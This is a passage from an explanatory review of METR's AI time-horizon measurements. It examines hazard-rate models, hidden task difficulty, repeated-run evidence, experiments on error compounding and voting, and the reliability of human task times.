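Claude Opus 4.5 had a long T50 for its time but an unremarkable T80, which is the pattern a low k produces. Ord was therefore quite sure that its k would be closer to the human value. Instead, its k was similar to that of other models, while the scale of its curve resembled that of the human curve. He was "pretty puzzled" by this and suggested that the data for any single model may be too noisy to interpret. If so, the data are also a weak basis for comparing k between models.

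### How a constant hazard can appear to fall

A mixture complicates the agents' curves as well as the human curve, because tasks also differ from one another. Two tasks may each take a person an hour, but one may need only familiar tools while the other depends on a file format the agent has never seen. Statisticians call such hidden differences frailty, a term from the study of mortality, where some people are more likely to die than others of the same age.

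Suppose half of an agent's tasks are hard for it, with a half-life of 15 minutes, and the other half are easy, with a half-life of four hours. The hazard rate is constant within every task. At one hour, the agent completes about 6% of the hard tasks and 84% of the easy ones, or 45% overall. At four hours, it completes almost none of the hard tasks and half of the easy ones, or 25% overall.

The averages make the risk of failure appear to fall steeply, even though the agent never became less likely to fail on any given task. A constant hazard rate that gave a 45% success rate at one hour would give about 4% at four hours, but the average at four hours is 25%. If the averages are read as a survival curve, 55% of runs fail in the first hour, 21% of the remaining runs fail in the second, and 16% of those still remaining fail in each of the next two. The risk appears to fall because most runs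 on hard tasks had failed by the end of the first hour, and 93% of the runs that were left were on easy tasks.

METR's tasks seem to differ a great deal in this way. Nguyen and Fithian measured how often an agent's repeated runs on a task all succeeded or all failed. If the chance of success depended only on the agent and how long the task takes a human, this should have happened in about 60% of the sets of runs, but it happened in 83%. The result of one run therefore helps a lot in predicting the agent's other runs on the same task, even when the human time is already known.

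Nguyen and Fithian also estimated how difficult each task was for AI systems in general. Difficulty rose with human time overall, but it hardly rose between two minutes and half an hour. METR's half-hour tasks probably happen to be about as hard for AI systems as its five-minute tasks, so the shape of the curve depends partly on which tasks METR chose. Reading it as a survival curve would imply that agents hardly fail for nearly half an hour and then start failing again, which is much less likely.

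Hidden difficulty also affects estimates of reliability. In a February 2026 post, *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, Jonas Moss fitted a model to METR's data in which tasks that take humans the same time can differ in difficulty. The model has one success curve for a task of typical difficulty and a flatter one for the average over all tasks. According to Zhao's summary, the two curves give 80% horizons that differ by about a factor of ten. An agent might complete nearly all one-hour tasks of typical difficulty but less than 80% of all one-hour tasks, because a minority are close to impossible for it.

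### Zhao's proof

Ord mentioned the effect of mixing tasks in a 2025 footnote, and Zhao later proved it. The proof assumes that each task has a hidden difficulty that multiplies its hazard rate throughout the task. These difficulties can have any distribution, as long as it is the same for short and long tasks.

If METR's curve has a slope β of 1 or less, a mixture of tasks with constant hazard rates can reproduce it exactly, and so can a mixture of tasks with rising hazard rates. More generally, a log-logistic curve with slope β is compatible with any k within tasks that is at least β, but no smaller. The same holds for Weibull curves. Hamilton's fitted value of 0.6 therefore shows only that k within tasks is at least 0.6, so the hazard rate during a task could be falling, constant or rising.

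Hidden differences in difficulty can make a constant or rising hazard look like a falling one, but never the reverse, because the hard tasks fail first. As the human time increases, easy tasks make up more of the successes, so the averaged hazard falls faster than the hazard within any task. An exponential curve, as in Ord's first model, would have been more informative, because a perfect fit would have ruled out a falling hazard within tasks.

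Zhao checks which case applies by comparing the 80% and 50% horizons. The slope β is 1 or less whenever the 80% horizon is at most a quarter of the 50% horizon, and METR's published ratios meet that condition. Zhao also simulated an agent with a constant hazard rate on tasks of varying difficulty and fitted a Weibull curve to the results. The fitted k was 0.53, lower than the values that had convinced Ord.

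### What repeated runs add

METR runs each agent on a task several times, and Zhao uses these repeated runs to separate hidden difficulty from a changing hazard.

If the hazard rate is constant, requiring an agent to succeed twice on the same task has the same effect as doubling the task's length, because both double the agent's exposure to risk. The chance that two runs both succeed on a one-hour task should then equal the chance that one run succeeds on a two-hour task.

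The mixed tasks above follow this rule. At one hour, two runs both succeed on 0.4% of the hard tasks and 71% of the easy ones, which averages to 36%. A single run has the same success rates at two hours. Comparing single runs with pairs of runs therefore shows that the hazard is constant, although it seemed to fall in the single-run curve.

If the hazard falls during a task, the second hour adds less risk than the first, so a task has to be more than twice as long to have double the risk. If the hazard rises, a task less than twice as long can have double the risk. The distance between the single-run curve and the curve for pairs is 1/k doublings of human time. That distance is one doubling if the hazard is constant, more than one if it falls, and less than one if it rises.

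The next table applies Zhao's formula to an agent whose success curve has a slope of 0.8. Every row has the same single-run success curve, with a 50% chance of success at T50.

| Hazard within each task | Two runs both succeed at T50 | Distance between curves |
|---|---|---|
| Falling (k = 0.8) | 33% | 1.25 doublings |
| Constant (k = 1) | 36% | 1 doubling |
| Rising (k = 2) | 43% | half a doubling |
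| Every run on a task has the same result | 50% | none |

The figures for a falling and a constant hazard differ by only three percentage points. Measuring that difference takes many tasks and runs, and a small distortion in the data could outweigh it.

The comparison doesn't depend entirely on the Weibull formula. Zhao shows that if a task's average hazard rate up to each point never increases, the curves must be at least one doubling apart everywhere. Curves that are reliably less than one doubling apart therefore count against both a falling and a constant hazard.

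Another analysis of the same runs gives a similar value of k. *The reliability gap*, an October 2026 preprint by Alfredo Agustín Merlet Echavarría that Zhao summarises, estimated the task length at which an agent has a 50% chance of succeeding four times out of four. On average, this length was 2.3 times shorter than the ordinary T50 in METR's older data and 2.4 times shorter in the newer data. A constant hazard would make it four times shorter. In Zhao's model, these results correspond to a k of about 1.6, which means a rising hazard. Merlet Echavarría treats the figures only as a measure of reliability and does not discuss what happens during a task.

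Agents often look much less consistent outside METR's data. Princeton University researchers report, in their summary of findings for *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), that every model was substantially more likely to succeed at least once in several attempts than to succeed every time. Agents tended to choose similar kinds of action on each run but in a different order, and how much computation they used varied widely. This is compatible with the high agreement in METR's data, because a set of tasks can include many on which every run agrees and still include enough with mixed results to produce a wide gap between the best and the worst of several attempts. But it is a reason not to assume that agents are equally consistent on other kinds of work.

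### Zhao's results for METR's agents

Zhao applied the method to both of METR's public data releases. The older has 170 tasks and about 41,600 runs, and the newer has 228 tasks and about 24,000 runs. The two share 155 tasks, so the newer release is not an independent check on the older one.

For each model, Zhao estimated 1/k with a 95% confidence interval, then repeated the estimate under many variations, such as leaving out the shortest tasks or weighting tasks differently. An interval entirely above 1 would be evidence of a falling hazard. Zhao found no such interval for any model in either release, in any of the several hundred combinations he counted as formal evidence. As Zhao points out, this does not prove that there is no falling hazard.

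Zhao defines the leading models as those with a T50 of at least 100 minutes. Many of the intervals for these models lay entirely below 1, as they would if the hazard rose. The table shows how many were below 1 in each of four versions of the analysis.

| Runs and tasks included | Older release | Newer release |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs of runs | 5 of 5 | 9 of 10 |
| Only pairs from different batches | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
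| Only tasks with measured human times | 3 of 5 | 0 of 10 |
| Only tasks with estimated human times | not available | 0 of 6 |

Runs that start together may fail for a shared reason unrelated to the task, such as a server outage. Their agreement would then push the estimate towards a rising hazard, so Zhao grouped runs by starting time and repeated the analysis with pairs from different groups. For GPT-5 in the older release, 1/k was 0.30, with an interval from 0.12 to 0.54. For Claude Opus 4.6 in the newer release, it was 0.57, but the interval reached 1.05, so a constant hazard remained possible.

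The last two rows of the table weaken the finding most. When Zhao kept only the tasks with measured times in the newer release, the evidence for a rising hazard disappeared for all ten leading models.

Having fewer tasks widens the intervals, which could explain part of this, but the estimates also moved. Across all the models that Zhao could analyse in the newer release, the median of 1/k was 0.66 with every task included, 0.78 with only the tasks that had measured times, and 0.98 with only those that had estimated times. Both subsets therefore gave a median closer to 1 than the full set did. The three groups did not contain exactly the same models, but the pattern suggests that some of the apparent rise comes from mixing two kinds of task. Zhao lists two possible explanations, that the mix of tasks changes with length and that the human times contain errors, but has not established either.

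### The assumptions behind the result

Zhao's method needs several things to be true that METR's data cannot confirm.

The estimate requires the runs on a task to be independent once the task's difficulty is taken into account. Comparing different batches removes problems shared by runs within a batch, but not problems that persist for weeks, such as a fault in the scaffold. Zhao tested for extra agreement within batches and found no clear sign of it, but in simulations the test detected a modest correlation of 0.1 no more than 13% of the time. A correlation of at least 0.57 would be needed to move the estimate for any leading model in the older release to a constant hazard, while 0.26 would be enough for one leading model in the newer release.

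The spread of hidden difficulty must also be the same for short and long tasks. This is questionable, since METR drew its tasks from three collections built for different purposes. The estimate would also be biased if METR had rerun hard, long tasks more often than others. In one of Zhao's examples, this kind of uneven sampling turns a true value of 1 into an estimate of 1.14.

Random errors in the human times would normally raise the estimate of 1/k and so hide a rising hazard. Zhao's rough correction for these errors lowered the median estimate for leading models in the newer release from 0.52 to 0.43. But if the true times scatter around the recorded ones instead, the original estimate would be unbiased and the correction would be misleading.

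The method also assumes that the success curve is log-logistic. Zhao tried dropping this assumption, but the resulting intervals were too wide to be useful. In the older release, the fitted slopes for o3 and GPT-5 were already slightly above 1, which by itself would imply a rising hazard in Zhao's model. Zhao did not calculate how uncertain those slopes are.

Some of Zhao's time horizons also differ greatly from METR's. Zhao estimates a T50 of 2 hours 12 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 in the older release, whereas METR first reported 4 hours 49 minutes. Zhao says the procedure is not METR's official one, and it leaves out tasks with fewer than two usable runs. The distance between two curves may be less sensitive to such choices than the horizons are, but the disagreement with METR's figures is a reason for caution.

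Zhao's paper is a single-author preprint. Zhao states that AI assistants did much of the mathematical derivation, wrote and checked the code, and drafted the text, and that Zhao personally checked the proofs and results. The proof about success curves rests on established statistical results and is easy to illustrate with small examples like the one above. The evidence for a rising hazard depends on many more choices and needs confirmation from other researchers and new data.

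### Two readings of a rising hazard

Even if the estimates are right, they do not establish that agents lose track of their goal during a task. That conclusion also depends on what Zhao calls the prefix assumption, that a long task behaves like a short one that continues. METR's data cannot test this assumption because METR never observes the same task at several lengths.

If the assumption holds, a k above 1 means that an agent becomes more likely to fail as it works, perhaps because earlier errors make later ones more likely. Without the assumption, a k above 1 means only that difficulty grows faster than the time a person needs. A task that takes a person twice as long would expose the agent to more than twice the risk, but the extra risk could be present from the first minute.

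Missing skills could produce the whole effect. The agent described earlier that lacked 2% of the abilities its tasks required has the success curve of a constant hazard, because each further requirement carries the same risk. But all its runs on any one task have the same result, so the curve for pairs is the same as the curve for single runs, and Zhao's method would give a hazard that rises without limit. The agent never loses track of anything, but longer tasks are more likely to require an ability it lacks. This breaks the assumption that hidden difficulty is spread in the same way at every length.

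This possibility also means the result fits poorly with the view that failures become less coherent as tasks lengthen. The evidence for a rising hazard, which might seem to support that view, is that an agent's runs on the same task tend to agree. Zhao's estimates for GPT-5 in the older release imply that two runs at its T50 both succeed about 44% of the time. After one failure, a second attempt would succeed about one time in eight, compared with one in three under a constant hazard and a curve of slope 1. At least when METR scores a whole task as a pass or a fail, stronger evidence of a rising hazard requires more consistent failures.

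To separate the two readings, Zhao proposes running agents several times on each of several nested versions of the same task, such as the first quarter of a project, the first half and the whole project. The opening part would then be equally difficult in every version, so any change in the risk per hour would have to come from what happens later. Researchers could also insert errors to see whether the agent recovers.

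## Do agents compound their errors or correct them?

METR scores runs only at the end, so time horizons can't show whether an agent corrected its mistakes along the way. Other researchers have built tasks simple enough for a program to check every step, and Zhao points to such experiments as a direct way to study what happens during a task. Most of these experiments test models from 2024 and 2025 on artificial puzzles, and those models are much weaker than the best agents of 2026.

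### Keeping a running total

Sinha and colleagues tested whether a model can carry out a plan, separately from whether it can think of one. They gave each model a dictionary that assigned whole numbers between −99 and 99 to common five-letter words. On each turn the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. For example, if "alarm" is 88 and "coach" is −31, the total is 88 after the first word and 57 after the second. The model was given both the plan (the sequence of words) and all the knowledge it needed (the dictionary), so it only had to execute the plan.

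The researchers tested open models from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, and had them answer without written reasoning. All but the smallest models got the first total right almost every time. But even the best model, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. A model with a constant accuracy of 99% per turn would take 69 turns to reach that point. Qwen3-32B must therefore have averaged at most about 95.5% per turn over those 15 turns.

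Larger models stayed accurate for more turns, although they had little advantage on the first turn. Models were nearly perfect at either operation alone, whether looking up a number or adding two numbers. Their accuracy declined slowly when they had to add given numbers to a running total, and faster when they also had to look the numbers up. The difficulty seems to come from keeping the total up to date while doing something else.

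Sinha and colleagues also measured turn accuracy, which is how often a model adds the right number to its previous total. A turn can count as correct even if that total was already wrong. Turn accuracy fell as the runs went on, whereas it would have stayed constant if errors were independent and equally likely at every step.

### Planted errors

A model's accuracy per turn might fall because the conversation gets longer or because it fills up with the model's own mistakes. To separate these explanations, Sinha and colleagues edited the history so that a chosen share of the model's earlier answers were wrong, then measured its accuracy on turn 100.

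Accuracy was lower on turn 100 than on the first turn even when the history was completely correct, so length alone reduces accuracy somewhat. Accuracy fell further as the researchers planted more errors in the history, an effect they call self-conditioning. Their explanation is that training teaches a model to predict the most likely continuation of a text, and after many wrong totals, another wrong total is a likely continuation.

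Larger models handled long tasks better than smaller ones did, but they were no better at handling errors in their history. Three models with more than 200 billion parameters (Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and the largest Qwen3) were almost perfect on turn 100 when their history was correct, but their accuracy dropped when it contained mistakes.

Self-conditioning begins only after a first mistake, so it can't explain why most runs contained a mistake within 15 turns. It matters more when an agent has a chance to recover. For instance, a coding agent that breaks a feature can repair it, but the repair becomes less likely if the mistake also makes its next few edits worse.

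Sinha and colleagues looked for the same pattern in failed runs that other researchers had annotated. They estimate that something similar to self-conditioning occurred in 20% of failures on GAIA (a test of general assistants), 33% on WebShop (a simulated online shop) and 48% on ALFWorld (a text simulation of household chores). This evidence is much weaker than the evidence from planted errors, because they searched for agents that kept repeating their mistakes, and an agent may do that because it has found no better approach.

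### What explicit reasoning changes

When Qwen3 models reasoned before each answer, self-conditioning disappeared. Their accuracy on turn 100 was about the same however many errors the researchers had planted in the history, even when every earlier answer was wrong. The Qwen3 models had learned to reason through reinforcement learning. Gemma3 models that were instructed to think step by step still did worse when the history contained errors.

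Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may make a model focus on succeeding at the task instead of continuing the text in front of it. They also removed the reasoning from earlier turns, which may have reduced the influence of past mistakes. The researchers read the models' reasoning and found that it did not refer back to earlier answers. The models seem to have been protected from their earlier errors without finding and correcting them.

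Turn accuracy, as the experiment defines it, would count a corrected error as a mistake. Suppose the true total is 57, a planted error changes it to 60, and the next word is worth 10. A model that notices the error and answers 67 has the correct total, but it would be marked wrong because it added 7 to its previous answer instead of 10.

Asking the models to check their previous total before continuing had mixed results. Gemma3 models improved in the early turns, but the checking filled their context windows and their accuracy collapsed sooner. Qwen3 reasoning models barely improved and sometimes made new arithmetic errors while checking. Deleting older turns helped more, because the latest total contains everything a model needs to continue, but few real projects can be continued from the latest turn alone.

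The researchers also gave models many words at once and looked for the longest list that each could add up with at least 80% accuracy. Without written reasoning, DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 could not manage more than six words. GPT-5, which reasoned first, managed 2,176, compared with 432 for Claude Sonnet 4, 384 for Grok 4 and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. By the compounding rule, GPT-5 left about one error uncorrected in every 10,000 steps and Claude Sonnet 4 about one in 1,900. GPT-5 may have made more errors in its reasoning and fixed them before answering.

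### How much depends on the task

Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, compared nine models on four kinds of task, with 10,664 runs in total:

- keeping several account balances up to date through a series of transactions
- following the value of one variable through a series of assignments, most of them irrelevant
- applying a series of edits to a short piece of text
- following a hidden chain, where the agent must inspect each point to learn where the next one is

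Among the first three, success generally fell most slowly for following a variable, faster for tracking account balances and fastest for editing text. Mittal concludes that the structure of a task matters almost as much as the model's ability. A wrong edit spoils every later version of the text, but a mistake about an irrelevant variable does no harm. An agent can therefore seem better at recovering from mistakes on one task than on another only because fewer of its mistakes on the first task affect the result.

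The hidden chain is closest to an agent's usual work because the agent chooses its own actions and can't plan the whole route in advance. The table shows success rates for five of the models. The last column is the 16-step success rate that the compounding rule predicts, which is the square of the eight-step rate.

| Model | 2 steps | 4 steps | 8 steps | 16 steps | Predicted for 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
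| Qwen2.5-72B | 100% | 100% | 87% | 13% | 76% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 100% | 100% | 67% | 27% | 45% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 100% | 93% | 67% | 0% | 45% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 100% | 20% | 7% | 4% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 100% | 47% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The three strongest models did much worse at 16 steps than the compounding rule predicts. Every success rate is a multiple of one fifteenth, so each probably comes from only 15 attempts, but the gap for Qwen2.5-72B is too large to be chance. These results count against Mittal's main claim that success declines geometrically, as the rule predicts, although a geometric curve fit better than the two alternatives in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task.

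Mittal also reports that average accuracy per step fell from 58% in the first third of long runs to 44% in the last third, and takes this as evidence of a rising hazard rate. But agents rarely recovered after their first error, so average accuracy can fall even if the hazard rate is constant, because more runs have already gone wrong by the later steps. For example, if an agent has a 5% chance of a first error at each step and never recovers, 77% of runs are still correct after five steps and 60% after ten.

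Another of Mittal's results seems to conflict with Sinha and colleagues' finding that deleting old turns helps. When Mittal shortened the context but kept the number of steps the same, success fell faster as tasks got longer. Mittal suggests that the agents lost earlier reasoning they still needed. If so, the effect of removing context depends on whether the agent still needs what was removed.

Some of the study's numbers deserve little weight. Mittal gives an average per-step reliability of 61%, which would mean about a 2% chance of completing eight steps, but projects 42%. The projections may average over model-task pairs with very different reliability. GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku also date from 2024, so their collapse within 16 steps is weak evidence about current agents.

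### Sudden collapse on repetitive work

Hou and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models*, gave leading models tasks that repeat one simple operation, such as replacing letters in a string according to a rule. They also used integer addition and a type of multiplication from quantum mechanics. Success did not decline exponentially with length, as the compounding rule predicts. It stayed high up to a certain length and then collapsed. The researchers describe the probability of getting all N items right with the formula

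success = exp(−β₀ × N × α^(N − 1))

Here β₀ is the model's basic error rate and α sets how quickly errors accumulate as the output gets longer. If α is 1, the formula gives the ordinary exponential decline. The next table uses invented values, with a β₀ of 0.001 in both columns.

| Number of items | Success if α = 1 | Success if α = 1.02 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 95% | 88% |
| 100 | 90% | 49% |
| 150 | 86% | 6% |
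| 200 | 82% | 0.003% |

An increase of only 2% per item turns a gradual decline into a steep one. Tests of this imaginary model on lists of up to 50 items would give little warning of how badly it does at 150.

Models fail in similar ways on copying tasks. *SepSeq* (2026) reports that a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model correctly copied every list of up to 256 numbers, but only 14% of lists with 257 to 512 numbers and none of the longest lists. The reasoning version started failing at shorter lengths, so explicit reasoning does not always help.

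*Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy* (2026) tested newer models in July 2026. They too made more mistakes as the text grew longer, both on strings of 128 to about 4,000 ones and zeros and on lists of 200 to 500 items. The researchers also built strings of a fixed length by repeating a short pattern with small random changes. The models copied these strings less accurately as the number of repetitions rose, much as a person can lose their place when copying nearly identical lines.

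A model that loses its place may still be trying to copy the string, so it has not necessarily lost its goal. These failures may also matter less for agents, which can use tools. An agent with a command line can copy a file of any length with one instruction. Sinha and colleagues also made models do the arithmetic themselves. These experiments therefore measure how reliably a model executes steps unaided, which may be a small part of what determines a time horizon.

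### A million steps by voting

Even a model with a noticeable error rate can complete an extremely long task if a procedure catches its errors. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated this with the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, solving it takes at least 1,048,575 moves. Leading models that wrote out the whole solution had usually failed beyond five or six disks (31 or 63 moves).

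Meyerson and colleagues used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model without built-in reasoning, and called it separately for each move. Each call included the previous move, the current position and a rule for choosing the next move. The rule alternates between moving the smallest disk one peg clockwise and making the only legal move with any other disk. The model returned a move and the new position, which the program passed to the next call. No call included the history of the puzzle, so the model had no old mistakes to imitate.

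For each move, the program kept asking for answers until one had k more votes than any other. If the model is right with probability p, and all its wrong answers are the same, the correct answer wins with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p) / p)^k)

Meyerson and colleagues found an error rate of roughly one in 1,000 among the model's shorter responses. The table shows what the formula gives for that rate.

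| Required lead (k) | Chance of a wrong move | Expected errors in the whole puzzle | Chance of a perfect solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no voting) | 1 in 1,000 | about 1,050 | practically zero |
| 2 | about 1 in a million | about 1 | 35% |
| 3 | about 1 in a billion | about 0.001 | 99.9% |

Each extra vote in the required lead makes errors about 1,000 times rarer. The researchers used a lead of three, and the system completed the puzzle without error.

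The formula assumes that errors are independent, so the researchers tried to prevent repeated ones. They discarded responses longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format, because these often came from confused reasoning. The error rate rose to around 10% for responses beyond about 700 tokens. Even so, one move took 18 votes to settle. In the wrong answers the paper prints for that move, the model misread which end of a list was the top of a peg.

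Sinha and colleagues found that voting helped little with a 12-billion-parameter Gemma3 model. When they gave the model two words per turn without letting it reason first, it usually got the total wrong, and voting can't help when the correct answer is rarely among the votes.

The Hanoi system's reliability came from the whole procedure. With an error rate of one in 1,000, the model alone would have a 50% chance of completing 693 moves without an error. People supplied the rule and divided the puzzle into steps, and the program stored the position, determined when to request another move and compared the votes. The model supplied answers that were usually right, and it seldom repeated the same error.

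### Errors that voting cannot remove

In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) found a puzzle on which voting often fails. In Checkers Jumping, red and blue checkers start at opposite ends of a row with one empty space between them, and the player has to swap the two sides. With n checkers on each side, the solution takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves. The researchers again supplied the strategy and asked for one move per call.

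Most moves were easy, but each model had a few on which it made the same mistake more than half of the time. On those moves, adding votes makes the wrong answer more likely to win. In many of these errors, the model chose the right move but copied the new position incorrectly, writing one checker too many or too few in a long row of the same colour.

Pushkin and Abbé's solution is to have the model look ahead. When its answers for a move disagree, they ask it to write out sequences of eight moves, starting from the current position or the one before it. They discard any sequence that conflicts with moves already made, then choose the next move by vote. The table shows the share of puzzles that two models completed with each method.

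| Model | Checkers per side | Moves | One move per call | With voting | With looking ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 11 | 143 | 14% | 76% | 100% |
| o4-mini | 12 | 168 | 0% | 16% | 56% |
| GPT-5.2 | 13 | 195 | 0% | 20% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 14 | 224 | 36% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 16 | 288 | 4% | 96% | 100% |

With voting, GPT-5.2 completed nearly all of the 288-move puzzles but only a fifth of the 195-move ones. The shorter puzzle happened to contain moves that this model was more likely to get wrong. Different models made errors on largely different moves, so the difficulty depended on the model as well as the puzzle. An average error rate per step would not predict this result, because it hides differences in difficulty between individual steps.

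Looking ahead works partly because a mistake can produce contradictions a few moves later, so the model can notice the mistake and revise it. A model's own correct work also seems to help it, which is a favourable form of self-conditioning. On the hardest move of one puzzle, GPT-5.2 was right about half the time when it started from that move, but essentially every time when it started two moves earlier. Isolating every step protects a model from its past errors but also removes the benefit of its past correct work.

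With this method and 13 checkers on each side, o4-mini used about seven million tokens per solution, nearly five times as many as with simple voting. The researchers ran GPT-5.2 and o4-mini at low reasoning effort and without tools, so the results understate what these models could do. A model that can't reliably write out every move of such a puzzle may still be able to write a short program that solves it.

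### What repairing an error shows

A system can repair errors by comparing its work with a target much closer than the final goal, as an agent does when it only fixes the latest error message. In the Hanoi system, voting compares several proposals for the next move, and looking ahead checks whether the next few moves fit together, but neither compares the position with the finished puzzle.

If the voters in the Hanoi system had accepted a legal but wrong move, the next call would have applied the same rule to the wrong position. The prompt did mention the final goal, but the model didn't need it to follow the rule. The system therefore completed more than a million steps without any part of it having to steer towards the final outcome.

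Nothing unforeseen happens in the Towers of Hanoi, so this result does not refute Soares's argument that long tasks require wanting. He had in mind work where surprises make complete plans impossible, whereas a plan for the whole puzzle fits into two sentences. The result does show that the number of steps is poor evidence of goal coherence if someone has already worked out what each step should be. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that some important problems may not divide into small, easy steps. They have had early success letting models divide up multiplication problems themselves, but dividing up an open-ended project would require something to keep track of the intended final result.

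Researchers could plant errors in an agent's work to help show how distant a target it uses to guide that work. For example, they could secretly make a legal but unhelpful move in the middle of a puzzle. An agent that only checks whether each move is legal would miss the error, but one that compares the position with the solution it is aiming for could notice it and work out a new route. Researchers could then plant errors whose effects become visible one step later, ten steps later or only in the finished work. An agent that catches only the errors visible one step later is checking its steps, while one that also catches those visible only in the finished work must be comparing its work with the outcome it was asked for.

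## Does human time measure how long an agent must stay on course?

The time a task takes a person does not reliably measure how long an agent must stay on course. Agents usually finish much faster than people, so completing an eight-hour task doesn't show that an agent pursued a goal for eight hours. Nor does it show that the agent stayed on course through a long series of steps, since the task may take a person eight hours only because one step is hard to work out. A single hard step gives an agent little opportunity to lose track of its goal.

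Suppose one task is to move an old program to a new version of a software library. It needs 240 small edits, each of which takes a person two minutes and has to fit with the edits before it, so the task takes eight hours. An agent that gets each edit right 99.9% of the time and never repairs a mistake completes the task on 79% of its runs. Another task, fixing a bug, takes a person one hour. The fix is a single line, but finding it requires an unusual idea, and the agent succeeds only on the 20% of runs where it has that idea.

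The agent is far better at the eight-hour task, although that task requires it to keep track of its aim for much longer. Its failures on the one-hour task have nothing to do with persistence. If a newer model learns the unusual idea, its success rate on that task could rise to nearly 100% without it getting any better at keeping to a goal. Time horizons could therefore grow through knowledge alone if long tasks tend to contain more such ideas than short ones.

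### Longer tasks are usually harder tasks

METR's longer tasks seem to require more expertise as well as more work. In a three-second task that Kwa and colleagues describe, the agent identifies which of four files is a shell script. In a nine-minute task, it fixes a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation, and in an eight-hour task, it makes a program for testing financial trades run 30 times faster by writing custom code for graphics chips. An agent that fails the eight-hour task may have lost track of what it was doing or may not know how to write such code well enough, but it gets the same score either way.

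Nguyen and Fithian examined how closely a task's difficulty follows the time humans need for it. They used the results of 26 AI models on METR's 228 tasks to estimate an ability for each model and a difficulty for each task. METR assumes that every doubling of human time makes a task harder by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian instead estimated this relationship from the data and found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Raising a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart.

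The flat stretch is hard to explain if human time measures how long an agent is exposed to the risk of going astray. With a constant hazard rate, an agent that completed half of all two-minute tasks would complete a 30-minute task about once in 33,000 attempts. Nguyen and Fithian's curve implies that it would do nearly as well on the 30-minute tasks as on the two-minute ones.

However, this mostly affects estimates for older models. The estimates for six models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes changed substantially, and some moved outside METR's 95% confidence intervals. For longer tasks, difficulty rises fairly steadily with human time, so human time does predict how well recent models perform. This could be because longer tasks require more persistence, more knowledge or both.

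Nguyen and Fithian also found that their ability scores, once rescaled, accounted for 99.6% of the variation in the logarithm of METR's time horizons. They chose the rescaling to give the best match, but it had only two adjustable numbers. They suggest that METR's method may be inadvertently measuring a different kind of AI capability. A chart of general ability at software tasks would look much the same as METR's chart of time horizons.

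A researcher writing as shash42 had noticed something similar in December 2025. *How to game the METR plot* reproduced the growth trend from each model's overall success rate, the lengths of the tasks and an assumed slope. The calculation did not take into account which tasks a model had completed, so a model that failed the short tasks and completed the long ones would have received the same time horizon as one that did the reverse.

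### Whose time counts

The length of a task also depends on who does it. When Kwa and colleagues gave some problems from METR's own software to contractors and to its maintainers, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long. At those ratios, a problem that takes a maintainer ten minutes would take a contractor between 50 minutes and three hours.

Agents' success rates were consistent with the contractors' times and lower than the maintainers' times would predict. Contractors' times are therefore more useful for forecasting what agents can do, but neither group's times measure how long an agent must keep to its goal. The contractors probably spent much of their extra time learning the code, which an agent can read far more quickly. Replacing the contractor with a maintainer would shorten the task's recorded length without changing what the agent has to do.

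The recorded times are also rough. METR (2026) estimated that 80% of individual timed attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length. For the expert estimates, used instead of measurements for 29% of the tasks, 80% fall within a factor of four. Because the largest values in such noisy data are more likely to be too high than too low, the tasks with the longest recorded times are probably shorter than recorded.

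To estimate how much noise in the human times affects the time horizons, METR added more noise, measured how the horizons changed, and extrapolated back to zero noise. The result suggested that correcting for the noise could lower the leading models' T50s by about 30%, though METR could not rule out a reduction as small as zero or as large as 60%. Treating every task longer than eight hours as an eight-hour task lowered recent T50s by 10 to 15%.

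Other choices shorten the recorded times. METR leaves out failed attempts because people often failed for reasons it considers irrelevant. It acknowledges that the measured lengths would be longer if it treated a failed five-hour attempt as evidence that the task takes more than five hours.

People's motivation matters too. The post *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* uses a different measure, based on where an AI model's success curve crosses the human one. Based on METR's existing human results, Claude Opus 4.5 had basically caught up with people, which produced the absurd figure in the title. If people with better incentives did about twice as well on the longest tasks, the horizon by this measure would be only 35.9 minutes. METR's T50 is much less sensitive, but the example shows how limited the data are on what people can do on long tasks.

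### How few long tasks there are

In 2025 the leading models' time horizons grew from about one hour to more than four. According to shash42, METR's original collection had only 14 tasks that took one to four hours. Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed nearly 60% of the tasks that took one to two hours but none of the six that took two to four. Most of those six came from cybersecurity contests.

Shash42 suspected that Anthropic had been cautious about training its models in cybersecurity, where attackers can use the same skills. If so, the model's 59-minute time horizon partly reflected a decision about training data. Failures caused by limited cybersecurity training would not show how long the model could pursue a goal.

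The larger 2026 collection has the same weakness at greater lengths. It contains no task longer than 30 hours, and METR considers the choice of tasks the main source of uncertainty in its results. When METR left out the publicly available tasks, Claude Opus 4.6's T50 fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. The difference came mostly from a few eight-hour machine learning tasks. On four of these, Opus 4.5 had succeeded between 0% and 50% of the time, and Opus 4.6 between 86% and 100%.

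Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR thinks the high scores are legitimate. In all four tasks, an agent tries to improve a measured result as much as it can. Opus 4.6 seems particularly good at such optimisation problems, and these four tasks added nearly five hours to its time horizon.

When there are few long tasks to constrain the fitted curve, better results can also lower the estimated time horizon. METR changed the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes. Its T50 fell from 12 hours to 9 because removing the failures on easy tasks made the curve steeper.

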